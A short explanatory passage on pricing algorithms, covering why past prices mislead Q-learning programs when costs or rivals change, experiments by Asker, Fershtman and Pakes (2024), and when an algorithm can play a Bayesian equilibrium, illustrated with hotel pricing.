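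Past prices are useful to a pricing program only while they remain a good guide to what the rival will charge. If a new tariff raises the rival's costs, a seller with an explicit model can work out new prices that day, while a program without one has to wait for new data. If the sellers' costs are related, the program also needs a separate record of the rival's prices for each of its own possible costs, because its own cost helps predict the rival's next price. The program will have few records for rare costs, but an equilibrium strategy has to give a good price for those costs too.

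The rival may also be learning, so its prices keep changing in response to the program's own. Q-learning assumes that a given price always has the same average payoff in a given situation, which is false in such a market. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* describes experiments by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2024) with Q-learning programs that had no memory of past prices. Programs that could calculate the profit from every price reached competitive prices, while those that saw only the profit they earned stayed above that level.

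An algorithm can play a Bayesian equilibrium without holding beliefs, but only if its inputs include its own cost or capacity and its record of rivals' prices is long, recent and detailed enough to substitute for those beliefs. A hotel's program may meet these conditions on ordinary weeknights, when similar prices recur, but not during an annual festival that fills the city.
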